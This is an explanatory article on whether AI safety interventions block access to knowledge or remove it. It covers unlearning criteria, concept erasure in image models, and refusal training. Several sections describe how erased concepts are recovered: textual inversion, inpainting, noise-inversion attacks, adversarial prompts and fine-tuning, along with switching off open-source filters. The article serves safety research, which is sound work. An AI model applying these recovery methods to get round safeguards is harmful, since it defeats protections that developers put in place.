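# Blocking access to knowledge versus removing it in AI safety interventions

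## What is the difference between blocking access to knowledge and removing it?

Developers of AI models sometimes want a trained model to stop using something it has learned, such as a private phone number or the steps for making a pathogen. They can block access to the knowledge, which closes a route from it to the output but leaves it inside the model, or they can remove it entirely. An ordinary user who asks a question may see no difference until somebody rewords the question, trains the model further or examines its internals.

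Blocking access to knowledge can leave it in a language model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, while removing it does not. Suppose a developer wants a model to stop giving the year the World Health Organization (WHO) was founded, 1948. The developer could fine-tune the model, which means training it briefly on chosen examples. If every example pairs a question about the WHO's founding with a polite refusal, the model learns to decline, but the year can still be in its weights. Rewording the question, inspecting the weights or fine-tuning the model on other subjects may then recover it. Alternatively, the developer could train a new model from scratch on the same texts minus every passage that gives the year away. With this model, those methods will produce nothing better than a guess.

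An access path is any route by which stored knowledge reaches an output or an action, such as a prompt, a computation inside the model, or a tool the model uses. Blocking, which many papers call suppression, closes one or more access paths but leaves the knowledge in the weights. Removal means that the weights hold no usable information about the target, either because someone erased it or because the model never learned it. Prevention is removal achieved during training, by keeping the model from learning the target. The simplest way to do this is to filter the training data, as with the new model above.

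Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it lacked certain material. The developer specifies a forget set (the material the model should lose) and a retain set (the material on which it should perform as well as before). This definition covers only behaviour, so the model may still contain the knowledge. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) raised this problem early, using the example of a network that classifies pictures of handwritten digits. Deleting the network's output for "9" makes it label every nine as some other digit, but it may still contain information about nines and merely suppress it at the last step.

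### Removal measured in bits

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal strictly, using the WHO's founding year as an example. If the WHO had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the training texts would say 1949, and the trained weights would be slightly different. An unlearning process that removes the fact should produce weights that do not depend on which year was true. The weights may still vary because training involves chance, but that variation must not be related to the true year.

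In symbols, Y is the answer, θ the weights after training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Removal holds if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

Here I denotes mutual information, the amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It equals H(Y) − H(Y | U(θ)), the uncertainty about the answer before seeing the weights minus the uncertainty left afterwards. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

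If 1948 and 1949 are equally likely beforehand, H(Y) is 1 bit. When the fact is intact in the weights, they determine the year, so the remaining uncertainty is 0 and the weights carry 1 bit. A filter outside the model that deletes the year from every answer leaves the weights unchanged, so U(θ) = θ and they still carry 1 bit. The same is true after refusal training if someone with the weights can still work out the year.

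Partial recovery falls in between. Suppose an attacker working on the treated weights names the right year 88% of the time and errs equally often in either direction. The uncertainty left is

−0.88 log₂ 0.88 − 0.12 log₂ 0.12 ≈ 0.53 bits,

so the attack has extracted about 0.47 bits. The weights hold at least that much, since an attack is a computation on the weights and cannot add information about the year that they lack. The scale is far from linear: 60% accuracy corresponds to 0.03 bits, 75% to 0.19 and 99% to 0.92. The 88% is an illustration. Deeb and Roger report a figure that looks the same, that fine-tuning on other facts brought back at least 88% of accuracy, but theirs is a ratio of two accuracies and does not belong in this formula.

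Under this definition, a model trained to give wrong answers can still contain the information it was meant to lose. Suppose the treated model reliably says 1949 when the truth is 1948, and would say 1948 if the truth were 1949. Its accuracy is zero, but its weights still contain the full bit of information, because an attacker can get the right answer by choosing the other year. A score well below 50% on a two-way question is therefore evidence that the information is still there. Similarly, Golatkar and colleagues showed that developers who judge forgetting by changes in the model's error on a sample can end up making that sample more noticeable.

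Deeb and Roger restrict the definition to questions that nobody could answer by guessing. Even after a model unlearned the date the WHO was founded, its general knowledge would still rule out a date a million years ago. The restriction matters because much of a model's knowledge follows from other things it knows.

### The retraining standard

An older standard compares models instead of answers. It grew out of privacy law: a person withdraws their data, and the developer owes them a model that resembles one that never saw it. Call the whole training set D and the forget set F. Exact unlearning means that the treated model has the same probability distribution over weights as a model trained from scratch on D without F. The comparison has to be between distributions because two training runs with different random seeds end in different weights. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026),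 in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set out the usual approximate version, which borrows from differential privacy, a method for bounding what a computation reveals about any one record. For every set R of possible weights,

Pr[retrained model in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[treated model in R] + δ,

and the same with the two models exchanged. When ε and δ are both zero, the distributions are identical.

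Golatkar and colleagues proved that this kind of comparison puts an upper limit on the measure in bits. For any property of the forget set and any way of reading the treated weights, the information that the reading gives about the property is at most the average divergence between the treated model and a comparison model that never saw the forget set. Zero divergence therefore means zero bits, provided the retained data do not reveal the property. A model can also reach zero bits with a large divergence. For example, setting every weight to zero leaves no information about 1948, but the result is very different from a retrained model.

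The two standards give different results when the retained data reveal the fact. Suppose the forget set contains an encyclopedia entry on the WHO, while the retained texts include a report on its fiftieth anniversary in 1998. A model retrained without the entry can still work out that the WHO was founded in 1948. It meets the retraining standard, even though its weights still contain the information needed to determine the year. Golatkar and colleagues accept this deliberately, because they count only the additional information that the forget set supplied. That is reasonable for a person who wants their own records withdrawn, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to stop anyone from getting a pathogen recipe out of the model if the retained data still reveal it.

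Triantafillou and colleagues use "untraining" to mean reversing the effect of the particular examples in a forget set, and "unlearning" to mean reversing the effect of every example of a concept, including those outside the forget set. They illustrate this with a model that classifies shapes and a forget set of one star and two circles. After untraining, the model still classifies the two circles correctly because many other circles remain in the data, but it fails on the star because few other stars remain. After unlearning, it fails on all circles and stars. If the model never memorized any of the examples in the forget set, untraining requires no change to the model.

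For dangerous knowledge, removal corresponds to the wider comparison, with a model that never trained on any instance of the target. Nobody can list every instance in a web-scale training set, so this comparison model is usually hypothetical. Even when the forget set is fully specified, the finished weights do not prove what data the model trained on. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that different datasets can yield the same model, so a developer could "unlearn" without modifying anything. They concluded that an auditor can check only which algorithm the developer ran. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) instead replaces the unknown retrained model with a statistical test of independence on the model's outputs, which is closer to the criterion in bits.

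### Why the line is one of degree

The zero-bit criterion is precise but hard to apply to a large language model, because computing I(U(θ); Y) directly would require training many copies of the model in many alternative histories. Researchers instead attack the treated model. If an attack recovers 1948 without anyone having supplied it, the year was in the weights, but if the attack fails, the year may be gone or the attack may be weak. Deeb and Roger acknowledge this limit in their own test, which a method could pass without removing anything if it hid each fact in a different part of the network. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) has a similar limit. It estimates how much information about which texts were in the forget set is still shared between the model's activations before and after unlearning. Because the estimate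 is a lower bound, a high value shows that information remains, but a low value doesn't show that it is gone.

Mutual information also ignores effort. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, explain the gap with intercepted messages in cipher. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would decode them, yet they are close to useless to a reader without the key. Xu and colleagues therefore fix a family V of prediction methods that the observer can actually use, and define usable information as

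I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where each H_V is the smallest expected error, on a logarithmic scale, that any method in V achieves without and with sight of X. If V contains every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information. If V is small, the value can be near zero while the mutual information is high. Decryption then creates usable information, although it adds none in Shannon's sense.

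A blocked fact is much like the enciphered message. If V covers only plain questions typed by a user, the usable information about 1948 may be almost nil. If V also includes clever prompts, then access to the activations, then fine-tuning, the usable information may rise towards the full bit, even though the starting weights are the same. The practical meaning of "no usable information" therefore depends on who is trying to recover the fact and what resources they have. Researchers can measure how many examples, or how much computing time or expertise, recovery requires, and can show that one method makes recovery harder than another does. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) sorts safeguards into levels on this basis. The lowest, behavioural suppression, holds against people who can only query the model under standard conditions. The next, attenuation, weakens the internal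 representation without eliminating it. The highest, true forgetting, would hold against an adversary who has the weights, and the survey calls it an open challenge for large language models.

### Facts and capabilities

Safety concerns are mostly about capabilities rather than single facts, such as a founding year. A capability is what a model can do with facts, the context a user supplies, and the tools it can operate. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes knowledge as typically localized, whereas capabilities combine many pieces of knowledge and are spread more widely through the weights. A model that has lost one chemical synthesis route may reconstruct it from other chemistry that the developer had good reason to keep.

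*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example in which an animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big, striped cat is a tiger, and something big and striped that gallops is a zebra. Even if the tiger is removed perfectly, as if no training text had ever mentioned one, the features that define it remain because they also define cats and zebras. A user can then write the definition of a tiger into the prompt, and the model can reason about tigers again. The paper calls this "ununlearning". It works just as well on a model retrained from scratch, so better removal would not prevent it, and the paper concludes that developers will need to filter prompts and outputs regardless.

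*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports that a model which no longer recalls a fact can often work it out from related facts it still knows, without the user supplying anything. For example, it can find the year of an event by subtracting fifty from the year of its fiftieth anniversary. The paper proposes mapping these chains of reasoning and computing a minimum cut, the smallest set of links whose removal breaks every chain. This removes the knowledge more thoroughly than deleting the fact alone, but it also deletes information that is harmless in itself.

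A model can also keep a capability it gained from data it was meant to unlearn. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, imagine a developer who trains a model on mathematical reasoning traces copied from a competitor without permission, and later has to make the model unlearn them. The model can refuse every question in the copied set and still solve new problems with the skill it gained there. In this case the retraining standard is stricter than a test on individual facts, because it requires removing the skill too, unless a model trained without the traces would also have it.

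The definition in bits does not extend to capabilities. The test that Deeb and Roger built on it needs facts that are independent of one another, and they note that such a set is hard to construct for a skill like coding. Triantafillou and colleagues describe a similar problem, that an ability such as edge detection may arise from so many different examples that "the data without it" has no natural meaning. Claims of removal are therefore much better supported for facts than for capabilities.

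### What researchers call unlearning

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo et al., 2024) distinguishes two goals that are both called unlearning. Targeted removal eliminates the influence of particular training data on the weights, and the reference method is to delete that data and retrain the model. Targeted suppression makes unwanted outputs less likely, through further training or filters around the model. This standard for removal is weaker than requiring the weights to hold zero bits of information about the target knowledge.

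They argue that neither goal can replace the other. Suppression can leave the information in the weights, and removal guarantees little about outputs. A model retrained without one phone number has seen many others and may still generate that one. A model retrained without the copyrighted pictures of Spiderman may have seen people in Spiderman costumes. Widening the forget set to comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would make the model lose a great deal that nobody meant to target. A filter that catches Spiderman probably has to contain information about Spiderman, so knowledge removed from the model remains in the system.

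Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, sort methods by whether they are intended to remove knowledge or suppress it. The removal group is mainly gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the material to be forgotten (the forget set), and its variants. The suppression group includes training on "I don't know" answers, altering prompts and diverting activations. However, they conclude that gradient ascent also suppresses knowledge rather than removing it. In cases they review, adversarial prompts or later fine-tuning brought the material back. The treated model also still distinguishes the forget set from other text, and the presence of forget-set material in a prompt triggers the failure to answer. They know of no theory that guarantees removal from a large language model, but they think many commercial deployments do not need it.

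Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for matching a retrained model. They object to its use for lowering the probability of chosen outputs, scrambling activations, overwriting one fact with another, training refusals, and filtering at the time of use. The confusion also affects benchmarks, some of which count less overlap between a model's answer and the true one as better forgetting. A blanket refusal scores very well on that measure, while a properly retrained model might still get part of the answer right and score worse.

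The main practical objection is that nobody can afford to retrain a frontier model for comparison. Yoon and colleagues answer that researchers can state which proxy they used, or describe their goal as non-disclosure, without claiming more, which seems right. Their use of "unlearning" is less secure, since Triantafillou and colleagues, who made a similar complaint in the same year, use the word for erasing whole concepts and rename the retraining problem. The label doesn't show what happened to the weights, so it is more useful to ask what knowledge can still be recovered from a treated model's weights, and by whom.

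The table sorts four families of intervention on that basis. The image-model entry concerns cross-attention, the layers through which a text prompt influences the image. The methods in this entry vary the most, because *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) found that some erasure methods guide generation away from a concept while others destroy the model's knowledge of it.

| Family | What the intervention changes | Access path it closes | Provisional place |
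|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention edits in image models | Weights that link the prompt to the picture | The text prompt | Blocking, with differences between methods |
| Refusal training | Weights, so that the model declines | Direct requests | Blocking |
| Unlearning in language models | Usually weights, so that answers on the forget set fail | Ordinary questions, sometimes internal computations | Often meant as removal, mostly blocking when tested |
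| Restrictions on tools | The system around the model | Actions through the tool | Blocking, with the weights untouched |

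## Does editing cross-attention remove a concept from an image model?

A cross-attention edit changes how a prompt influences the image but leaves the layers that generate the image unchanged. Researchers have tested such edits mostly on Stable Diffusion, a family of image models whose weights anyone can download. In these models, the edits stop most ordinary prompts from producing the unwanted concept, but the concept often returns when someone reaches the image-generating layers another way, so the edits block access to the concept rather than remove it. Methods that alter more of the network can come closer to removal, though several also degrade images of other things.

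### How a prompt steers the picture

A text-to-image diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise. During training, developers add random noise to real images, and the network learns to predict that noise. To make a new image, a program starts from pure noise, uses the network to predict the noise, subtracts part of that prediction and repeats, often for 50 steps. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed form of the image, called a latent, and a decoder turns the final latent into pixels. In its earlier versions, the noise-predicting network is a U-Net, which shrinks its input and then enlarges it.

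The prompt enters the U-Net through the cross-attention layers. A text encoder first turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector c. Each cross-attention layer multiplies c by two matrices, which gives a key and a value:

k = W_k c and v = W_v c.

Each region of the unfinished image supplies a third vector, the query q. With the keys and values of all the words stacked into K and V, the layer's output for that region is

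softmax(q Kᵀ) V.

The match between query and key sets how strongly a word affects a region, and the value sets what the word adds there. Later layers turn the result into shapes and textures. According to *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the key and value matrices in Stable Diffusion 1.4 contain 19.2 million weights, a small part of the U-Net's roughly 859 million.

At every step the network also predicts the noise with an empty prompt. The sampler then mixes the two predictions, a technique called classifier-free guidance, which *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes as a linear combination. In its usual form this is

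ε(z, ∅) + ω (ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅)),

where z is the current latent, ∅ the empty prompt and ω a number, often around 7.5, that sets how strongly the prompt counts. The difference in brackets is the push that the prompt gives. A concept can therefore be present in two places, in that push and in what the network draws without any prompt.

Some safety systems leave the model's weights unchanged and subtract an extra term during generation to steer the image away from unwanted content. Others check the finished image. Stable Diffusion's own safety checker, for example, replaces a flagged image with a black one. In *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) point out that anyone with the code and weights can switch off either kind of filter. They describe changing the weights as harder to circumvent because it removes the knowledge itself.

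### The closed-form edit

Their method, Unified Concept Editing (UCE), rewrites the key and value matrices so that an unwanted word has the effect of a harmless one. The developer lists a set E of concepts to erase and a set P of concepts to preserve, each as a text vector. For every concept in E the developer also picks a substitute, such as "art" for an artist's name, and computes the output t that the old matrix gives for the substitute. The new matrix W minimises

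Σ_E ‖W c_i − t_i‖² + Σ_P ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖².

The first term measures how far the unwanted words still are from their substitutes. The second measures how much the edit has disturbed the words that should keep working. Both are quadratic in W, so the minimum lies where the derivative is zero:

Σ_E (W c_i − t_i) c_iᵀ + Σ_P (W c_j − W_old c_j) c_jᵀ = 0.

Moving the terms without W to the other side and multiplying by an inverse gives

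W = (Σ_E t_i c_iᵀ + Σ_P W_old c_j c_jᵀ) (Σ_E c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹.

This takes less than a minute and needs no training. The inverse exists only if the listed text vectors together span the whole space, so in practice the formula needs a third term. In *Empty SPACE*, Novello and Tonello (2026) use λ‖W − W_old‖², which penalises any change to the matrix and guarantees that the inverse exists.

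The edit can erase a fair number of concepts at once without much effect on other images. After Gandikota and colleagues erased 100 artists, images generated from ordinary captions matched their text almost as well as before. Their score on CLIP, a model that rates how well an image fits a text, fell only from 31.3 to 30.1. When 500 artists were erased, the score fell to 21.1 and image quality collapsed.

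A small example shows what the edit does and doesn't change. Suppose text vectors have three numbers, visual codes have two, and W_old has the rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). The vector e1 = (1, 0, 0) stands for an artist's name, e2 = (0, 1, 0) for "art", and e3 = (0, 0, 1) for a description of the artist's style without the name. W_old maps both e1 and e3 to the visual code (1, 0), which the later layers turn into an image in the artist's style. It maps e2 to (0, 1), which they turn into a generic painting.

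To erase the name, the developer redirects e1 to (0, 1) and preserves e2 and e3. The three vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, so the matrix to invert is the identity, and the formula reduces to

W = (0, 1)ᵀ e1ᵀ + (0, 1)ᵀ e2ᵀ + (1, 0)ᵀ e3ᵀ,

treating e1, e2 and e3 as columns. Its rows are (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). The name now gives a generic painting, but the description still gives (1, 0). A developer would hardly put a synonym on the preserve list on purpose, but leaving e3 off makes no difference here, because the λ term keeps whatever the edit has no reason to change. That term also weakens the edit itself. With it, e1 ends up at (λ/(1+λ), 1/(1+λ)), so at λ = 1 half of the old code is still there.

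An attacker who can feed in any vector, whether or not it corresponds to a word, has even more options, because every vector of the form (a, −a, 1) produces (1, 0) under the new matrix.

The developer can also redirect e3. W then has the rows (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), so no text vector produces (1, 0). Text can therefore no longer produce the style, but the layers that turn (1, 0) into brushstrokes have unchanged weights. The model still uses them when someone gives it a half-finished painting in that style.

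The example contains two pieces of knowledge, the look of the style and the link between that look and a name. The edit does overwrite the link, since the new matrix doesn't show that e1 once gave (1, 0). That may be most of what matters to an artist who objects to people using their name as a shortcut. With nudity or weapons, the problem is the look itself, and an attacker already knows what to call it.

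### Other inputs that bring the concept back

Real models have many cross-attention layers and overlapping text vectors, so experiments are needed to show whether they behave like the example. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, distinguishes guidance-based avoidance, which steers the model away from a concept, from destruction-based removal, which destroys the model's knowledge of it. After destruction-based removal, a prompt for the concept should push the model towards the nearest thing it can still draw.

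They applied seven methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and erased 13 concepts: ten objects, such as a church, a parachute and a garbage truck, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. The table, which uses figures from the paper's preprint, gives the percentage of pictures in which an image classifier recognised the erased object. The last column gives the percentage for concepts that were not targeted, so higher is better there.

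| Method | How it erases | Ordinary prompt | Optimised text vector | Half-made image | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Closed-form edit of keys and values | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| RECE | Repeats such edits on text vectors that still work | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-x | Fine-tunes cross-attention | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
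| ESD-u | Fine-tunes the U-Net | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | Trains towards the concept, then moves the weights the opposite way | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | Alternates a search for adversarial prompts with fine-tuning | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | Runs training in reverse on the concept | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

All seven look successful with ordinary prompts, but they differ under textual inversion, a search that leaves the weights fixed and adjusts only a text vector until the model draws the concept. This is the attack used on the small matrix above, run here on a real model for 3,000 steps with 100 example images. With UCE, it raised the rate at which the model drew the concept from 4.4% to 71.2%, close to the unedited model's 78.0%. With RECE, which also finds and redirects the equivalents of e3, the rate still reached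 58.2%. A second search, UnlearnDiffAtk, produced the concept 26.8% of the time with UCE and 6.5% with gradient ascent.

The search itself may supply the concept. Textual inversion was designed to let a model draw new subjects from a handful of photographs, so a vector fitted to 100 pictures of churches carries some information about churches. The low result for gradient ascent under the same search shows that the weights have to contribute too. But gradient ascent also cut recognition of unrelated concepts to 52.2%, against 75.0% for UCE, so part of its resistance may come from the model drawing everything less well. STEREO has the same weakness.

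Other probes supply part of a picture instead of a text vector. For inpainting, the researchers masked a square in the middle of an image of the concept and had the edited model fill it in. The classifier's scores range from 62% to 69% across all seven methods, but they are a weak measure here because the square covers only about a fifth of the picture and the rest still shows the object. CLIP similarity inside the square, a more informative measure, was 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE, 24.8 for gradient ascent and 22.7 for STEREO. The task-vector model scored 25.9 and filled in a recognisable piece of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, although it had resisted textual inversion well.

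For the partly generated images, the original model ran the first steps of generation and the edited model ran the rest. When the original model ran five of the 50 steps, UCE completed the erased object 42.7% of the time. With ten steps, the case in the table, the rate was 62.1%. STEREO's rate rose from 3.2% with five steps to 21.2% with ten. Gradient ascent's rose from 1.1% to 3.2%, so the early steps alone do not determine the outcome.

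The noise probe gives the model no hint of the concept. It adds fresh noise after each step, so the process can leave the path that the edit prepared. Under this probe, the concept appeared 30.7% of the time with ESD-x and 21.9% with UCE. The UCE figure needs some care because a standard sampler with ordinary randomness had already reached 18.3%, and the probe makes 24 images per prompt and keeps the one closest to the concept. The researchers also sketch a proof that enough noise gives the concept a positive probability of returning, but the sketch assumes that traces of the concept remain. Stronger evidence comes from individual cases in which noise brought back a church that neither text search could recover, including from models treated with gradient ascent and STEREO.

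Lu and colleagues also tracked what each model generated in place of the concept as the erasure grew stronger. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the outputs converged on one consistent substitute, as expected if the concept is destroyed, while the two ESD variants produced varied images. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that avoidance can sometimes produce a consistent substitute too.

UCE and ESD-x fit avoidance on all of these probes that distinguish between the methods. Gradient ascent fits destruction best, and task vectors and STEREO fit neither category cleanly. The NeurIPS 2025 abstract of *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* describes destruction as "potentially removing" the concept, which is more cautious than the preprint. On the project's website, Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing techniques rely on avoidance.

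### Recovery without any text

If the drawing layers still hold the concept, an attacker should be able to skip the prompt. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, 2025) did this by working backwards from images of an erased concept to the starting noise that would produce them. It found noise patterns from which the treated models generated high-quality images of the concept. The objection about supplied information is stronger here, because a starting pattern in Stable Diffusion 1.4 contains about 16,000 numbers, far more than a text vector, and could in principle carry much of the picture.

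Xiang and colleagues tested a range of erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 using TINA+, which also works backwards from images without using text. UCE reduced the rate at which ordinary prompts produced nudity from 35.6% to 0%, and attacks through prompts or text vectors succeeded between 4% and 15% of the time. TINA+ succeeded 41.5% of the time, nearly the same as its 42.4% on the unedited model. UCE had therefore blocked most access through text but hardly affected access without it. STEREO blocked every text attack aimed at producing images of Taylor Swift, but TINA+ succeeded in 94% of cases.

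The control is their own method, VisualErase, which TINA+ mostly fails to break: 0% for Van Gogh's style and for nudity, 6% for Taylor Swift. A noise pattern that carried the whole picture by itself should have worked there too. VisualErase starts from pairs of images, one with the concept and an edited copy without it, for example with clothing added. If z is the noised latent of the first image, with signal strength α and noise strength σ, and y is the clean latent of the second, the network trains to predict

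(z − α y) / σ,

which is the noise estimate that would turn the first image into the second. It does this both with the prompt and with an empty one. Leaving out the empty prompt raised TINA+'s success on Van Gogh from 0% to 66%, while training on the empty prompt alone left only 2%. Most of what TINA+ recovers is therefore in the predictions that the network makes without a prompt.

The same study varied which weights the training could change. When it could change only the cross-attention keys and values, which are the weights UCE edits, TINA+ still recovered the style in 46% of cases. Recovery fell to 2% when the training could also change the cross-attention query and output matrices, and to 0% when it could also change self-attention, the layers in which parts of the image influence one another. The limit thus comes mainly from changing only the keys and values, which act on the text,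 and less from staying within cross-attention. Queries and outputs act on the image, and changing them affects generation even without text input.

A score of 0% still doesn't establish that the concept was removed. None of the seven attacks that Xiang and colleagues tried involved training the model further. Some images from the model edited to remove nudity also had a censor-like blur over the relevant body parts, which may mean that the network still represents what belongs there.

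### Fine-tuning on unrelated pictures

Further training is a stronger test when the new pictures are unrelated to the concept, because whatever returns must come from the weights. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) called this return "concept resurgence" in *Unstable Unlearning*. In one experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.4, they erased 100 celebrities with each of seven methods, fine-tuned the models on pictures of other celebrities, and counted how often a face classifier recognised the erased ones. With ESD, the recognition rate rose from 14.4% to 95.0%, and with EraseDiff, another fine-tuning method, it rose from 0% to 69.3%. With MACE, which combines a closed-form edit with fine-tuning, it rose from 4.2% to 39.1%. With UCE, it rose only from 0.1% to 0.4%.

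So the method that is easiest to bypass by searching for a text vector is also the hardest to undo with unrelated training. The small matrix suggests why. Training on a text vector c changes W in proportion to (W c − t) cᵀ, so if c is perpendicular to e1, the column for e1 stays exactly as the edit left it. Unrelated training can therefore leave the name disconnected from the style, even though the model can still draw that style. A concept that doesn't return after unrelated fine-tuning may still be fully intact.

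Suriyakumar and colleagues analyse a simplified linear diffusion model along the same lines. They take C to be the directions that belong to the erased concept and show that the part of the fine-tuning gradient that falls in C is at least

2 √(1 − α) √γ,

where α is the share of signal in the noised image and γ the overlap between C and the directions in which fine-tuning pushes. They conclude that any overlap at all brings some resurgence. The bound is weaker than that, because γ is the smallest overlap among all the fine-tuning directions, and a single direction with none makes it zero. A second bound shows that the resulting change in the weights can be large where the training data vary little along C. They leave open whether either result carries over to real, nonlinear models.

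The researchers conjecture that UCE is stable because it maps a name directly to a more general concept, such as "a person", and that this works best when the concept is tied to particular words. But on at least one of the object tasks, ESD, UCE, MACE and SDD all showed what the researchers call incidental resurgence, where a prompt for something harmless produces an erased object, such as a car when the prompt asks for an airplane.

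The conjecture has held up reasonably well since. In *Erased but Recoverable* (November 2026), Li, Xiong and colleagues erased guns, nudity and Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.5. They then used DreamBooth, a common way to teach a model a new subject, to train each resulting model to draw one particular dog, using four photographs and 200 training steps. The table shows how often ordinary prompts produced the erased concept before and after this training.

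| Method | Gun | Nudity | Van Gogh |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 8% → 10% | 28% → 54% | 2% → 2% |
| ESD | 2% → 24% | 44% → 50% | 2% → 8% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% → 14% | 2% → 30% | 2% → 8% |
| SHACE | 0% → 6% | 2% → 6% | 0% → 4% |

UCE's rate again barely changed for the two concepts with clear names. For nudity, which a prompt can imply in many ways, the rate almost doubled after fine-tuning on four pictures of a dog, and two other fine-tuning techniques, LoRA and Custom Diffusion, raised it to 53% and 58%. Adversarial prompts succeeded 86% of the time even before fine-tuning, so the edit already gave little protection against a determined user.

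The nudity figures overstate how often the models produced nudity. Li and colleagues used the NudeNet detector and counted a picture as a failure if the detector found exposed feet, armpits or a belly. Xiang and colleagues found that NudeNet often flags harmless pictures and used a different judge, which is one reason they report 0% for UCE where Li and colleagues report 28%. The rise in the figures is more trustworthy than the figures themselves, since the same detector scored the pictures before and after.

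Co-Erasing, which learns from images as well as text, shows that an initial test can reveal little. P4D, a type of adversarial prompt, brought back nudity 12% of the time at first and 84% after the dog pictures.

SHACE is Li and colleagues' own method. They noticed that fine-tuning changes some attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, much less than others, and that these stable heads return more readily towards their original behaviour after an erasure. SHACE therefore freezes the 30 most stable heads during erasure, so that the erasure changes other parts of the model. Freezing them reduced the recovery rate for guns after DreamBooth from 34% to 6%, and the rate was still only 8% after 600 steps.

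This is resistance to accidental recovery. Li and colleagues state that neither SHACE nor the other weight-editing methods offer a general guarantee against explicit relearning, in which someone fine-tunes the model on pictures of the erased concept. Researchers have studied how little training relearning takes, and what can be concluded from it, more closely in language models.

### Newer image models

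Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which are small by 2026 standards. On larger models, closed-form edits often do worse even with ordinary prompts. Stable Diffusion XL has 340 million key and value weights in its cross-attention layers, compared with 19 million in version 1.5, and Novello and Tonello suspect that information about a concept is spread across them. After UCE had erased Van Gogh from the XL model, a CLIP-based classifier still recognised the style in 86% of pictures, compared with 100% before. Their variant, which forces most of the weights in these matrices to zero, lowered this to 72%, but it also reduced recognition of Picasso from 100% to 58%.

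Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, tested UCE on Stable Diffusion 3.5, on Flux and on two versions of Infinity, which builds images piece by piece instead of removing noise. They report "unlearning accuracy", the share of pictures in which a classifier does not find the erased concept. By this measure, UCE did not remove artistic styles from Flux. The classifier found the requested style in 31.8% of pictures before the edit and 32.6% after it, so the reported unlearning accuracy of 67.4% reflects how rarely the classifier recognised the styles even in the unedited model's pictures. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the recognition rate for styles fell from 62.1% to 38.2%. UCE worked better on objects, cutting recognition from about 95% to between 13% and 28%, depending on the model.

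Their own method, BLOCK, works even closer to the text. In the newer models, text information passes through a narrow layer before reaching the image-making network. BLOCK replaces this layer with a trained copy that splits the text signal into separate features, and redirects the features of an unwanted concept to those of an empty prompt. On Flux, this left 11.4% of pictures in the erased style and 6.8% with the erased object. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, it did worse than UCE on objects, leaving the erased object in 32% of pictures compared with 16%. Adversarial prompts from the Ring-A-Bell attack still succeeded 25.2% of the time on that model with BLOCK, compared with 43.4% with UCE and 58.1% on the original model.

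Kumar and colleagues call BLOCK persistent because it is part of the model, so a user can't simply detach it as they could a filter. This makes the block harder to lift, but it doesn't amount to removing the concept, because the image-making network behind the new layer keeps its old weights. Their tests also cover only attacks made through the prompt.

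## Does a model that refuses still have the knowledge?

A model that refuses usually still has the knowledge. Refusal training teaches a language model when to answer, and its objective includes nothing that reduces the model's knowledge, so refusal training is the clearest case of blocking among the four families. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested a model on questions about weapons. When the model had to pick an answer from a list, it did about as well on the questions it usually refused as on those it never refused.

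### What refusal training changes

A chat model begins as a base model, which developers train to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Most of its factual knowledge comes from that stage. Further training, called post-training, then turns it into an assistant, and refusal training is one part of this. In its simplest form, developers pair harmful requests with polite refusals and train the model to produce them. For a request x and a refusal made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

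L = −Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}).

The loss in refusal training falls as the refusal becomes more likely, and it doesn't include the answer the model would otherwise have given. Developers usually add harmless requests paired with helpful answers to the training data so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

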